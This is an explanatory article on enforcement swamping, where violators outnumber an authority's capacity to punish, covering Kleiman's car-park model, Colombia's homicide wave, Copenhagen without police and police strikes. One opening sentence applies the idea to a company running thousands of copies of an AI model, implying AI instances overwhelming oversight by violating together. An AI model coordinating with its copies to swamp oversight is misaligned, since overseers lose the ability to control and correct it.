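# Enforcement swamping when violators outnumber the capacity to punish

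## How a limited capacity to punish can hold either obedience or mass violation in place

Enforcement swamping is the fall in each violator's risk of punishment when violations grow faster than an authority's enforcement capacity, which is the greatest number of violations it can detect and punish in a given period. Police forces, courts and tax offices can handle only so many cases a year. They can pursue everyone who breaks a rule when few people do, but when many people break it, most escape punishment, and seeing this may lead others to break it too. The same problem can arise for a teacher with an unruly class, a government facing a crowd in a public square, or a company that runs thousands of copies of one AI model.

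### The car park

Mark Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, a report to the US Department of Justice on crime control, explained the mechanism with the example of a car park. Every day, 1,000 commuters choose between paying $10 to park legally and parking in an area meant for shoppers, where a ticket costs $30. One ticket-writer patrols the area and can write at most 100 tickets a day. The commuters care only about which option is cheaper.

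Suppose all 1,000 park illegally. Each then has a one-in-ten chance of getting a ticket. The expected sanction, which is the probability of punishment multiplied by its size, is 10% of $30, or $3. That is less than $10, so no driver gains by switching to the paid spaces. The ticket-writer issues $3,000 in fines every day, but the shoppers' area stays full of commuters' cars.

Suppose instead that all 1,000 park legally. A driver who then parks in the shoppers' area would be the only violator that day and would be certain to get a $30 ticket. Both situations are therefore equilibria, meaning that no driver gains by changing their own behaviour while the others keep to theirs. Kleiman nicknamed them Boston and Minneapolis. The two cities have the same drivers, fine and ticket-writer, and differ only in their starting point.

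Kleiman drew the boundary between the two states as a crossing of lines on a chart, but the algebra is short. Let M be the enforcement capacity, F the penalty, C the cost of complying and V the number of violators. If the authority spreads its punishments evenly, each violator's risk is the smaller of 1 and M/V. Provided the penalty exceeds the cost of complying, violation pays whenever F × M/V is less than C, which is to say whenever V is greater than

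V* = FM/C.

In the car park, the tipping point V* is 30 × 100 / 10, or 300 violators. Drivers gain by violating when there are more violators than this, so violation spreads, and lose when there are fewer, so it dies out. At exactly 300 they are indifferent, which Kleiman likened to a coin standing on its edge.

The formula also shows that mass violation becomes impossible when V* exceeds the number of drivers. A fine above $100 or legal parking at less than $3 would achieve that. Kleiman assumed that the law fixes the fine, so he considered hiring instead.

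| Ticket-writers | Tickets a day (M) | Risk if all 1,000 violate | Expected sanction | Tipping point (V*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% | $3 | 300 |
| 2 | 200 | 20% | $6 | 600 |
| 3 | 300 | 30% | $9 | 900 |
| 4 | 400 | 40% | $12 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100% | $30 | 3,000 |

With two or three ticket-writers, more drivers are fined but they all keep parking illegally, because even an expected fine of $9 is less than the $10 cost of parking legally. With a fourth, parking illegally costs more on average than paying, even if everyone does it. If 200 drivers notice first and start to pay, the same 400 tickets are spread over the remaining 800 cars, which raises the risk of a ticket to 50% and the expected fine to $15. Each driver who stops parking illegally therefore raises the risk for those who continue.

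Once fewer than 300 cars a day are in the wrong place, one ticket-writer can keep violation unprofitable, so the other three can move to another car park. In the book *When Brute Force Fails*, Kleiman (2009) compared this to a riot, where a police presence too small to stop the riot is more than enough once it has ended. All 1,000 drivers could still overwhelm the lone ticket-writer by agreeing to violate on the same morning, but Kleiman thought that drivers without such a plan would test the system one at a time and fail. A single ticket-writer can also break up the mass violation without extra staff by always starting from the front of the car park.

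### How more capacity can mean less punishment

In the short run, a crackdown is harsher than what it replaces. Four ticket-writers impose up to $12,000 in fines on the first day, and ten impose up to $30,000, compared with $3,000 before. But the $3,000 recurs every day for as long as the car park stays swamped, whereas the crackdown's fines fall to almost nothing once the drivers give up. Kleiman guessed that ten ticket-writers would need about a week to reach that point. Even if every commuter took a ticket on all five working days, the fines would total $150,000, which the old regime would have collected in fifty days.

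Most punishment, especially prison, harms the offender without anyone gaining, so less of it is a benefit. This may be less clear with a fine, which transfers money to someone else. Kleiman therefore suggested imagining that the attendant instead scratches the car's paint, doing $30 of damage.

Kleiman gave an even simpler example in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Al and Bob can each comply at a cost of $10 or risk a $15 penalty, and the authority can punish only one of them. Al chooses first. If Al violates, Bob does better to violate too, because a half chance of a $15 penalty costs him $7.50 on average, less than complying. Al can foresee this, so both violate and the authority punishes one. If the authority can punish both, each does better to comply, so doubling its capacity cuts violations from two to none and punishments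 from one to none.

A similar result holds even without a limit on capacity. In his 2005 report, Kleiman considered an authority that can set any chance of detection and any penalty. Such an authority inflicts the most punishment when its regime is slightly too weak to deter. Total punishment is the number of violations times the expected sanction for each. If everyone faces the same choice, this total rises as the regime gets stricter, until the expected sanction exceeds the burden of complying, and then drops to zero. If people's circumstances vary, it rises and falls gradually in an inverted U, peaking where the elasticity of offending (the percentage fall in offences for each one per cent rise in the expected sanction) passes one.

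Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, modelled offenders who can choose between a moderate and a severe crime. They found that, under some conditions, more enforcement per head makes both severe crime and complete obedience more likely. The extra investigations raise the risk of committing the moderate crime by more than they raise the added risk of moving up to the severe one, so an offender already committing the moderate crime has less reason to stop there.

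### What the model assumes

Drivers have to respond to risk, but they need not calculate it perfectly. Kleiman assumed only that people offend somewhat less when punishment becomes more likely or more severe. Durlauf and Nagin concluded that the certainty of punishment has a large deterrent effect, but they found little evidence that greater severity does much. Swamping is therefore more serious than the formula implies, because it reduces certainty. The $100 fine also looks like a poor remedy, because offenders apparently respond less to a tripled fine than to a tripled risk, while the formula treats the two as equivalent.

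They also have to perceive the risk roughly as it is. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, argued that people respond to the likelihood of punishment they perceive, which may differ from the actual one. Kleiman expected perception to lag behind changes in the actual risk. At a 10% risk, one ticket is ordinary bad luck, but tickets on two successive days have a probability of 1%, and on three days 0.1%, by which point a driver should suspect that something has changed. He therefore argued for sending ten ticket-writers even when four would be enough, because drivers easily notice near-certain punishment, while four ticket-writers might need weeks or months to convince them. Perception presumably also lags when the risk falls, so an overstretched authority can rely on its reputation for a while.

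The most disputable assumption is that capacity stays fixed while violations rise. If M grew in step with V, the ratio M/V would never fall and there would be no feedback. A fixed capacity is realistic over days or months, although governments can hire more staff over years. Bond and Hagerty gave the example of a tax inspector who has promised to audit every return that claims deductions above $100,000. If an unusual number of taxpayers make such claims, the inspector cannot keep the promise, because nobody can recruit and train staff at short notice.

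Enforcers can also give up. *Noncompliance and the limits of coercion* (Huckfeldt, 1989) presents a mathematical model of unpopular laws, which assumes that a state puts more resources into enforcement as violations rise but retreats beyond a saturation point. Huckfeldt cited marijuana at rock concerts after the mid-1960s, where the police had in effect stopped trying to enforce the law. If capacity shrinks as violations rise, swamping would be worse than in the car park.

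### When people differ

Kleiman's commuters are identical, and the all-or-nothing outcome depends partly on that.

Conscience reduces the number of people who might violate. Huckfeldt distinguished people who obey a law because it is the law, whatever the odds of punishment, and measured legitimacy by their share of the population. If 750 such people used the car park and the other 250 all parked illegally, one ticket-writer would give each violator a 40% risk of a ticket and an expected sanction of $12. Mass violation therefore could not last, and general obedience would be the only equilibrium.

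Differences in what people gain by violating have a less obvious effect, which Kleiman's figures can illustrate. Suppose that the cost of parking legally, including the walk and the lost time, varies evenly across the 1,000 drivers from nothing to $20, with the average still $10. Each driver now has a threshold, the number of violators at which parking illegally becomes worthwhile. It is 150 for a driver who would save $20 and 600 for one who would save $5. With one ticket-writer there are still two stable states, but in the high-violation state only about 816 drivers park illegally, and the tipping point drops from 300 to about 184. As ticketing capacity rises, the number of violators first falls gradually to around 500, then collapses when capacity reaches about 167 tickets a day.

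If the costs of complying are spread more widely, from nothing to $60, the collapse disappears. Half the drivers would now rather take a certain $30 ticket than comply. With one ticket-writer, about 947 cars are in the wrong place. Each additional ticket-writer lowers that number somewhat, until it reaches 500 with five ticket-writers and stays there. Each level of capacity has only one equilibrium.

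Bond and Hagerty reached a compatible result with a different model. In it, an authority can investigate only one of two people, who would gain equally from crime, and it chooses between them using imperfect signals. If both commit the severe crime, each has a one-half chance of being investigated, so general crime can last only if the gain is at least half the maximum penalty. Someone who offends alone is more likely to be investigated, though not certain to be, and general obedience can last only if this higher expected penalty outweighs the gain. When the gain lies between these two limits, either general crime or general obedience can persist. When it is smaller, only obedience can persist, and when it is larger, only crime can. Limited capacity thus makes two equilibria possible, but it takes evidence to establish whether a given city or tax system has them.

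### Where the idea came from

Each commuter's calculation comes from the economist Gary Becker, who analysed crime in *Crime and punishment* (1968) as an ordinary choice between costs and benefits. In his framework, the public decides how heavy the punishment should be and how much to spend on police and courts, which helps set the probability of conviction. One well-known implication, as Bond and Hagerty summarised it, is that the state can always save money by spending less on detection and raising the penalty enough to keep the expected sanction the same. Swamping complicates this because the probability of conviction also depends on how many other people are offending. Bond and Hagerty noted that most formal models of enforcement had left that out.

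Kleiman took the idea of a tipping point from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose best-known case was residential segregation. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) studied how individual choices about where to live can produce segregated neighbourhoods. In his model, all the white residents leave once the minority share passes a critical level. *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation* later tested this idea on US census data from 1970 to 2000 and found this pattern in most cities, with tipping points at minority shares of between 5% and 20%.

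In *Crime Rates, Sanction Levels, and Constraints on Prison Population* (1978), Daniel Nagin argued that more crime might lower the risk of punishment by straining the capacity of courts and prisons. Many studies had found that places with more crime punish a smaller share of it, and many readers took this as proof that punishment deters crime. But with a fixed number of police officers, prosecutors and judges, a rise in crime produces more convictions in total and a lower chance of conviction for each offence. Prisons have a similar limit. In the long run, the number of inmates per head equals the crime rate times the risk of imprisonment times the average time served. US incarceration rates had shown no long-term trend between 1930 and 1970. If crime doubles while the prison population stays level, the product of risk and time served must halve. Nagin judged that, for imprisonment, this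 constraint explained the negative link between crime and punishment better than deterrence did.

The sociologist Henry Pontell (1979), in *Deterrence and System Capacity*, the thesis behind his 1984 book *A Capacity to Punish*, examined the same possibility in California's counties from 1966 to 1974. He defined the capacity to punish as a relation between a court's resources and its workload, and found that heavy caseloads went with less certain and less severe punishment. He also pointed out that capacity differs between stages of the criminal justice system. Public alarm about crime raises police budgets more readily than court budgets, so a city may hire officers, make more arrests and overwhelm its prosecutors, who then drop cases or bargain them down. Unlike in the car park, where one person both catches and punishes, the number of offenders a criminal justice system can punish is limited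 by the stage with the least capacity.

Geerken and Gove (1977), in *Deterrence, Overload, and Incapacitation*, worked out how strongly punishment and crime should be linked for different types of offence under deterrence, overload and incapacitation theories. They found that the pattern in US metropolitan areas fitted deterrence best, though they warned that the data had many problems.

Swamping requires both deterrence and overload, which were treated as rival explanations in that debate. More crime has to lower the risk of punishment, as Nagin and Pontell held, and the lower risk has to lead to more crime, as Becker held. Either effect alone could produce a negative correlation between crime and punishment, so the correlation cannot show that both are present. To separate them, researchers need an outside event that changes either the number of offenders or the capacity to punish them,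 for reasons unrelated to the other.

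## Colombia's homicide wave and the case for two stable crime rates

Colombia's cocaine boom was close to such an event. Chileans controlled most of the processing and export of cocaine in the early 1970s, but after Chile's military coup in 1973 many traffickers fled or faced expulsion, and Colombians took over. They dominated the trade by 1982. In *Increasing Returns and the Evolution of Violent Crime* (working paper 1998, journal article 2000), the economist Alejandro Gaviria argued that the violence of this takeover overwhelmed Colombia's justice system and left some regions with a high crime rate that sustained itself.

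Colombia's homicide rate rose from about 22 per 100,000 people in the late 1970s to almost 80 in the early 1990s, according to Gaviria's *Comment on "Understanding High Crime Rates in Latin America"* (2010). In an earlier paper, he dated the break in the trend to between 1978 and 1980. Crime rose tenfold in some regions and barely changed in others. In Medellín, a centre of the cocaine trade, the homicide rate passed 400 per 100,000.

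Indictments for homicide stayed at around 5,000 a year while homicides almost tripled. In 1992, Medellín alone had about 8,000 homicides. Even the indictments overstate the risk of punishment, because many of the accused never faced trial and others bribed their way out of prison. Gaviria cited an estimate that a killer had a 3% chance of going to prison and a robber 1%. The imprisonment rate and the relative size of the police force hardly changed over the period, so punishment per offence fell, as in Nagin's argument about prison capacity.

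In Gaviria's account, traffickers killed their rivals and their opponents in government, and the extra cases overloaded a weak justice system. Other would-be criminals then noticed that the police and prosecutors were falling behind. Kidnappings, car thefts and bank robberies rose later than homicides, as one would expect if the system became overloaded gradually. Killings by traffickers made up less than 10% of homicides, and the conflict between the state and guerrillas accounted for less than 5%.

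Gaviria also described two other ways traffickers could have raised crime. They spread skills and weapons: foreign mercenaries taught explosives at schools that traffickers funded, and people in Medellín could rent grenades and rifles. Traffickers also became role models for young men, who came to see crime as a source of status. He treated these explanations as complements to congestion and supported them mainly with press reports and interviews. Congestion alone cannot explain why murders with firearms in Medellín grew by 1,211% during the 1980s while other murders grew by 100%, because it lowers a killer's risk of punishment whatever the weapon. It might explain some of the rise in both.

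### How the same conditions can produce two crime rates

Gaviria based his congestion argument partly on Sah's *Social Osmosis and Patterns of Crime* (1991). In Sah's model, people do not know their risk of punishment and estimate it from what happens to those around them. Past crime therefore affects present crime, and two groups in similar circumstances can have different crime rates.

Gaviria built a small numerical example on this model. Each person is active for five periods and observes five people in each. If C is the share of the population that offends, the true risk of punishment is 1 − C², with a minimum of 10%. The risk is thus 96% when a fifth of people offend and 36% when four-fifths do. Everyone starts with a belief equivalent to having seen four offenders, one of whom went to prison, and revises it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.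 A person's estimate of the risk is therefore

(1 + punished offenders seen) / (4 + offenders seen).

Suppose that the five age groups are equally large, that everyone sees an average sample, and that people offend whenever they put the risk of punishment below 35%. Newcomers put it at 25%, so they always offend. If nobody else does, C is 20%. A newcomer then sees one offender in the first period, who is almost certainly punished. This raises the newcomer's estimate to 39%, so they stop offending, and crime stays at 20%. If everyone offends, however, the true risk is 10%. The newcomer's estimate falls to 17% after one period, so they keep offending, and crime stays at 100%.

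Now suppose that an outside shock, such as a war between gangs, holds C at 80% for a time and then ends.

| Length of the shock | Share offending one period later | Two periods later | From then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 periods | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 periods | 80% | 100% | 100% |

After a short shock, enough people remember calmer times, when most offenders went to prison, and crime returns to its old level. After a shock of three periods, only the oldest group remembers those times. The other four groups offend even though the shock is over, which keeps the true risk of punishment at 36%, and the next newcomers learn from that risk. Economists call this hysteresis, meaning that a temporary cause has a permanent effect. Because people learn slowly, a low-crime society recovers from brief shocks, but a high-crime society would not respond to a brief crackdown.

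More crime can also make punishment more likely. Bar-Gill and Harel (2001), in *Crime Rates and Expected Sanctions*, modelled how the crime rate changes the expected sanction and found that the effect varied in direction as well as size. If a crime wave persuades voters to pay for more police, for example, it may raise the risk of punishment and so limit itself. Gaviria used a similar argument to explain why the idea of two equilibria had not fitted crime data from the United States. He thought American authorities reacted quickly when crime rose, while corruption and poor incentives for legislators prevented a quick response in Colombia.

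Baker and Miceli (2024), in *Multiple Equilibria and Equilibrium Selection in the Crime Commission Game*, started from the problem that an enforcer with a limited budget may be unable to carry out its threats if many people offend. An expectation of high crime can therefore fulfil itself, as can an expectation of low crime. They compared several criteria for predicting which will occur. One is payoff dominance, which selects the equilibrium that potential offenders prefer. In Kleiman's car park that is mass violation, which costs each driver $3 a day instead of $10. Another is the global games approach, which assumes that people have slightly different information about their situation. In its standard form, each person acts as if every possible number of violators were equally likely. A driver in the car park who acted this way would expect to pay about $9.90 in fines with one ticket-writer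 and $15.60 with two. By this criterion, two ticket-writers would be enough to make drivers with no history to go on obey, whereas Kleiman needed four to end mass violation once it was established.

In Bond and Hagerty's model, where the authority fixes its capacity in advance, the best penalties also depend on which equilibrium a society is in. Suppose two people can each gain $52 from a severe crime or $26 from a moderate one, and the penalty for either crime is $100. The authority can investigate only one person and tends to choose whoever seems to have done worse. If both commit the severe crime, each has a 50% chance of punishment and gains a net $2 on average. If switching to the moderate crime would cut a person's chance of punishment to 40%, that person would still lose $14 on average, so neither switches.

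If the authority cuts the penalty for moderate crime to $55, the first person to switch from severe to moderate crime gains $4 on average. The other person then has a 60% chance of punishment and would lose $8 by continuing to commit the severe crime, so they switch too. But when both commit the moderate crime, each loses $1.50 on average, so both stop offending. The lighter penalty ends severe crime without leaving moderate crime in its place. Where crime is already low, the same penalty cut may only make moderate crime more tempting.

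### Whether Colombia had two equilibria

If otherwise similar regions can settle at either a low or a high crime rate, their rates should form clusters. Gaviria tested this with the 1992 homicide rates of 25 Colombian states. Dividing the states into two groups reduced the variance within groups by 68%, and dividing them into three reduced it by 88%. Because grouping reduces this variance even in data without clusters, he also drew 500 artificial samples from a distribution with a single peak, where the average reductions were 59% and 73%. The three groups of states centred on about 47, 111 and 216 homicides per 100,000 people. The pattern remained in the 1990 data when he adjusted for schooling, income, public services, police numbers and the turnover of governors.

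This is suggestive, but the margin over the artificial data is modest, and an average does not show how often chance alone would produce a result as strong as Colombia's. The highest group also consists of a single state, Antioquia, which contains Medellín. Antioquia may instead have had more homicides because it had more of the drug trade. Gaviria replied that traffickers committed few of the killings themselves, but he also believed that they had spread guns, skills and violent values, which could raise homicide in the same places without any congestion.

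Inequality might also explain some of the differences between states, and Gaviria's adjustment did not include it. Buonanno and Vargas found a strong association between inequality and crime across Colombian municipalities. Inequality changed little during the homicide wave, however, so it cannot explain the rise.

The fall in punishment also has several possible explanations. Traffickers murdered judges, which could have reduced the courts' capacity, and corruption could have kept indictments low regardless of the number of killings. Because the cocaine boom changed both the number of offenders and the capacity to punish them, it cannot isolate the effect of either. It also raised the profits of crime. Together, these changes could produce more crime and less punishment even in a society with only one possible equilibrium. The falling chance of an indictment also does not show that the lower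 risk caused further killings.

Evidence from the United States gives some reason to doubt that homicide spreads by imitation. *Crime and Social Interactions* (Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman, 1996) estimated how much people's criminal behaviour depends on that of others, and found a strong effect for petty crimes such as theft and almost none for murder. *Is Crime Contagious?* (Ludwig and Kling, 2007) used a housing experiment that moved families to different neighbourhoods, and found no evidence of contagion. But neither study covered a place where drug cartels were training and arming recruits.

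A temporary shock with a lasting effect would be better evidence for two equilibria. Crime would have to stay high after the drug profits, weapons and attacks on judges had gone, or stay low after a temporary crackdown had ended. But Colombia's cocaine trade did not end, and a persistent cause can keep crime high without a second equilibrium. In 2010 Gaviria himself described the drug trade as one of the fundamental determinants of crime.

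Colombia's later decline is also inconclusive. According to the European Union Agency for Asylum's *Homicides and massacres*, the national homicide rate was 25.4 per 100,000 in 2024, about the same as in 2015 and less than half its level in the 1990s. That is close to the rate before the wave. In Medellín, homicide fell in the early 1990s as the city lost its place in the cocaine trade, which suggests that the killings partly depended on the trade. The rate still remained very high, as hysteresis would predict, until a second steep fall. By then the city had more and better policing, but it had also built schools and libraries, improved public transport and set up programmes for young people at risk. Gaviria thought it difficult to separate the effects of these changes. He also observed that the most successful programmes in Latin America had reduced crime by more than elasticities from US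 data would predict. Either a tipping point or the combined effect of several reforms could explain this.

Later research has advanced the theory more than the evidence. *Modeling the Underlying Dynamics of the Spread of Crime* (McMillon, Simon and Morenoff, 2014) calculated tipping points for a model in which crime spreads through contact, but used no crime data. *A dynamical systems analysis of criminal behavior* (McMillon, Morenoff and colleagues, 2025) fitted a related model to a survey of young Americans, but left out contagion and used linear equations, so its results do not test for two stable crime rates.

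Fu and Wolpin (2018), in *Structural Estimation of a Becker-Ehrlich Equilibrium Model of Crime*, were the first to use real data to estimate a model with several possible crime rates. They studied property crime in 238 US metropolitan areas in 2008. In about 80% of their simulations, an area had two possible equilibria. They calculated that Atlanta's crime rate would be 15% lower if it had the same type of equilibrium as Philadelphia, which would remove almost all of the difference between the two cities. The same adjustment explained almost none of the difference between Houston and Philadelphia.

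However, Fu and Wolpin assumed that more crime lowers the chance of arrest, so their estimates show how much congestion would matter if that is true. To distinguish different equilibria from hidden differences between cities, such as the efficiency of the police, they assumed that the hidden differences vary smoothly from one area to another. They then attributed sudden jumps in crime between similar areas to different equilibria. If a few cities had exceptionally corrupt police forces, Fu and Wolpin could have mistaken those cities' higher crime for a second equilibrium.

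## What happens to crime when police vanish, multiply or are overrun

On 19 September 1944, the German occupiers of Denmark arrested much of the country's police force. They deported about 2,000 officers to camps in Germany, the rest went into hiding, and Copenhagen had no police until the German surrender seven months later. The prosecutor Trolle (1945), in *Syv Maaneder uden Politi* ("Seven Months without Police"), thought the Germans wanted to stop the police from attacking them from behind during an Allied landing. If so, the reason for the arrests was unrelated to ordinary crime, which makes them closer to an experiment on the capacity to punish than Colombia's cocaine boom was.

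### Copenhagen without police

In the days after the arrests, reported thefts rose to about 110 burglaries and 50 bicycle thefts a day, from a daily average of about 110 thefts of all kinds in 1943. Trolle believed the true number was at least twice as high, because many victims would not report a crime to the Germans who now occupied the police headquarters. Insurers told him that daily claims had tripled, then settled at about double the 1943 level within three or four weeks. Thieves also took more each time, sometimes emptying whole flats. Claims, normally 35% to 50% of premiums, reached three to six times premiums. Burglars stole two typewriters from one businessman and returned the following night for two more.

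Robbery rose more slowly but much further. Copenhagen had 10 reported robberies in 1939 and 116 in 1943. The later figures include resistance raids for cars and petrol, which the owners reported to avoid German suspicion. Trolle estimated the number of these raids from January onwards.

| Period | Reported robberies | Political raids among them | Other robberies per half-month |
|---|---|---|---|
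| 1943 | 116 | not given | at most 5 |
| First half of November 1944 | about 40 | not given | at most 40 |
| Second half of November | about 60 | not given | at most 60 |
| Last two weeks of December | 114 | not given | at most 114 |
| First half of January 1945 | 73 | not given | at most 73 |
| Second half of January | 133 | about 30 | about 100 |
| Second half of February | over 170 | about 60 | about 110 |
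| March | 151 | about 50 | about 50 |
| April | 99 | about 40 | about 30 |

The robberies also became more dangerous. Before the arrests, most robbers knocked down drunken restaurant guests and took their money. Afterward, they usually carried revolvers or pretended to. Some victims gave up their wallets when a robber pressed a toy pistol or a tobacco pipe into their side.

From 25 October, an unarmed municipal guard patrolled the streets. It began with about 30 people on duty at a time for the whole city and grew to about 1,000 members. The guard made some 3,300 arrests in half a year, roughly as many as the police normally made in that time. Because there was far more crime, each offender's risk of arrest must have fallen. Almost nobody investigated crimes afterwards, so the guard could catch people only in the act. Trolle's office received up to 100 reports a day and answered most with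 a printed notice that it could do nothing for the time being.

Judges imposed much harsher sentences than usual, with little apparent effect. Trolle concluded that a good chance of detection deters offenders more than a severe punishment they will probably escape, which matches later research on the certainty and severity of punishment. Even the normal chance of detection had been modest, as in 1943 the police had solved 13 robberies, roughly one in nine, and about 7,000 of 40,000 thefts, roughly one in six.

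Some offences did not rise noticeably. Passers-by stepped in when people broke traffic rules, so minor offences in plain view increased little. Rumours spread of attacks on women, but hospitals admitted very few rape victims. Reports of sexual offences almost stopped, and Trolle thought this was because victims saw no point in reporting them. Theft victims, by contrast, needed a report to claim insurance. His office turned away most reports of fraud and embezzlement, so it is not possible to tell from its records whether these increased. Killings rose from about one a day to more than four a day in late April, but most were political. The prosecutors did not investigate shootings, and Trolle thought some people might have shot a rival or a spouse without any official response.

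One small case resembles Kleiman's car park because almost any household could commit the offence. A family that lost its ration coupons could get new ones, but normally had to pay a fine of about the lost coupons' black-market value, since it might have sold them. Without police, nobody could collect the fines, and reports of lost coupons soon rose sixfold. The prosecutors and the city's statistical office then agreed that the office would issue no new coupons until the family had paid. They handled about 3,000 such cases in six months without police having to pursue anyone.

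Trolle thought that robbery had risen partly through imitation. Some people began robbing as soon as the police had gone, and others followed when they saw that it was possible. Swamping requires this kind of imitation, but in Copenhagen the Germans had removed the capacity to punish before crime rose. In the car park formula, a capacity of zero puts the tipping point at zero, so everyone who cares only about cost should violate. Most people in Copenhagen did not, and went on with their daily lives.

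The formula also doesn't explain why robbery fell after February while the police were still absent. Trolle was inclined to think that a fashion for robbery had passed, though he expected robbery to stay far above normal. He also considered whether the guard had caught enough robbers to cause the fall, whether political tension had distracted the robbers, and whether victims had stopped reporting. Tension seems an unlikely explanation, because total crime reports rose from about 3,000 a month in midwinter to 5,000 in April. A fall in reporting is harder to rule out, because the midwinter total was below the 1943 average of about 4,200 a month even though crime had clearly increased.

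### Strikes in Montreal and Brazil

Police strikes provide more evidence, though strikers choose when to strike. In Montreal on 7 October 1969, the police morning shift went to an arena to discuss strike tactics instead of starting work at 8 a.m. According to Time magazine, the first bank robbery had happened by 11:20 and shops began to close by noon. That evening, taxi drivers led a crowd of several hundred to storm the garage of a limousine company that held the exclusive right to serve the airport. Rioters overturned and burned buses, and snipers fired from nearby roofs.

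The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Murray Hill Riot (Montreal's Night of Terror)* reports that the disturbance lasted about 16 hours. One police officer was killed, about 30 people were injured, more than 100 were arrested, and there was $2 million of damage. It ended after the government called in the army and Quebec's legislature ordered the police back to work. Firefighters were also on strike, and the city was already suffering bombings and bank robberies. The taxi drivers who stormed the garage had a grievance of their own, so the absence of police explains their opportunity better than their motive.

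In the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, the effects took longer to appear. The state's military police, who patrol the streets, stopped work in February 2017 to demand better pay. Brazilian law forbids them to strike, so their wives and other relatives blocked the barracks gates, starting on Friday 3 February. *Greves policiais* (Bachett and Caruso, 2025) reconstructs the events from news reports and interviews with residents.

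The civil police union counted 8 homicides on Saturday, 17 on Sunday and 43 on Monday. On Saturday, the state's security secretary told the public that incidents were not increasing and that the emergency number was working normally. Life in richer districts continued much as usual until Monday, when looters attacked shops in several towns, the office for stolen vehicles received 200 reports in 24 hours, and buses stopped running. Bachett and Caruso argued that people take time to absorb the absence of police, and that videos of looting and shootings on social media sped this up. In Montreal, bank robbers apparently reacted within a few hours.

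Soldiers began patrolling on Monday. The union counted 17 homicides on Tuesday, 12 on Wednesday and 16 on Thursday. The soldiers may have brought the number down from Monday's peak, but most people were also staying at home. By 14 February, with more than 1,000 military police back at work, the daily number had fallen to 5, roughly the rate before the strike. The relatives kept the last barracks blocked until 25 February.

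Official and union counts range from 210 to 224 homicides over the 22 days. The size of the increase is unclear because Bachett and Caruso gave two incompatible figures for the normal rate. They reported an average of 6 a day, but also described Monday's 43 as half the number expected in a month, which implies about 3 a day. Homicides during the strike were therefore either about 60% above normal or more than three times the normal number. Residents also reported that a death squad had carried out executions on Sunday night, and some people suspected that police officers linked to the strike were involved. Gangs were also fighting over territory. These killings provide little evidence of whether ordinary people offend when they think they will escape punishment.

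Studies of Brazilian strikes with better baselines also found increases in homicide. *Police and Crime* (Cardoso and Resende, 2018) compared municipalities between 2010 and 2014 and found a sizeable effect. Mancha estimated that military police strikes raised daily homicides by 45% over the average for 2000 to 2020, and by 65% on the second and third days. Homicides had not been rising before the strikes. *What happens when the police go on strike?* (Aziani, 2022) studied a 2020 strike in the state of Ceará, using weekly data from 2015 onwards to forecast how many homicides would have occurred without the strike. The actual number was 110% to 250% higher. Mancha warned that such studies need to separate the effect of missing patrols from that of gang conflicts, which can escalate when the police withdraw.

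Homicide in Espírito Santo increased several times over within days and fell back almost as quickly, with no sign that a few days of lawlessness had created a new stable level. This fits Gaviria's example, in which a short shock leaves no lasting trace.

### The effect of a few more officers

Ordinary changes in police numbers are much smaller, and simple comparisons of cities can be misleading about their effects. Cities with more crime tend to hire more police, so crime and police numbers may rise together even if every additional officer prevents crime. Economists therefore use quasi-experiments, which rely on an outside event, rather than random assignment by researchers, to isolate the effect of police on crime.

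Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004), in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, studied car theft in Buenos Aires after a terrorist bomb destroyed a Jewish community centre in July 1994, killing 85 people. The government then posted police guards at Jewish and Muslim institutions, whose locations had nothing to do with car theft. Car thefts fell by about 75% on the guarded blocks relative to blocks without guards, but there was no measurable fall a short distance away. The result suggests that a visible officer deters thieves within a very small area, but it does not show how much a city would gain by hiring more officers for ordinary patrols. Only 37 of the 876 blocks had guards, and Donohue, Ho and Leahy later argued that some thefts might have moved to other blocks.

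After the bombings of 7 July 2005 in London, the police increased their deployment in five central boroughs by about a third for six weeks. Draca, Machin and Witt (2011), in *Panic on the Streets of London*, found that crime there fell by about 11% relative to the rest of the city. This implies that 1% more policing reduced crime by 0.3% to 0.4% (an elasticity of −0.3 to −0.4). The attacks might also have reduced crime by keeping people away from the centre. However, crime returned to its earlier level as soon as the extra officers left, even though fewer people than usual were still travelling on the Underground.

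The rebound also suggests that crime in central London was not just above a tipping point. If it had been, six weeks with a third more policing could have moved it to a lower rate that lasted after the officers left. A longer or larger deployment might have done this, so the rebound is not evidence against a tipping point further below the existing crime rate.

*More COPS, Less Crime* (Mello, 2019) compares US cities whose applications for federal police-hiring grants scored above and below the funding cutoff during the 2009 recession. Cities above the cutoff increased their police numbers by about 3.2% relative to those below it, and the cost of crime to victims fell by about 3.5%. Robbery, theft and car theft accounted for most of the fall. The funded cities scored higher partly because their finances or crime were worse, so the comparison assumes that the two groups would have followed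 similar trends without the grants. Additional officers may also have been unusually valuable during the recession.

Random errors in police counts also make police appear to have less effect on crime than they do. In *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?*, Chalfin and McCrary (2018) compared two official counts of police officers in American cities from 1960 to 2010 and found that they often differed. They considered such errors a more serious problem for studies of year-to-year changes than the tendency of high-crime cities to hire more police. Using each count to correct the other, they estimated elasticities of −0.34 for violent crime, −0.17 for property crime and −0.67 for murder. The method works only if the errors in the two counts are unrelated, and it does not by itself remove the effect of crime on hiring.

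American police departments had about 5% fewer officers at the start of 2023 than three years earlier, according to surveys by the Police Executive Research Forum, an organisation of police leaders. With an elasticity of −0.67, a loss of that size would raise murder by about 3%. But murder rose by nearly 30% in 2020, before most of the losses, and FBI figures published in 2025 show that it fell by about 15% in 2024, when many large departments were still short of staff. Other causes must have been much stronger, though having fewer officers may still have made crime somewhat higher than it would otherwise have been.

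### Why moderate elasticities do not show tipping

Swamping adds a loop to these estimates, whose strength is easy to work out. Suppose that capacity is fixed and that crime rises by e per cent when the risk of punishment falls by 1%. If something raises crime by 1%, the risk per offence falls by about 1%, which adds another e per cent of crime. That lowers the risk again, and so on. The total increase is

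1 + e + e² + … = 1/(1 − e) per cent.

If e is less than one, each round is smaller than the last and crime settles at a slightly higher level. If e is one or more, the rounds do not shrink and crime keeps rising, as happens at a tipping point.

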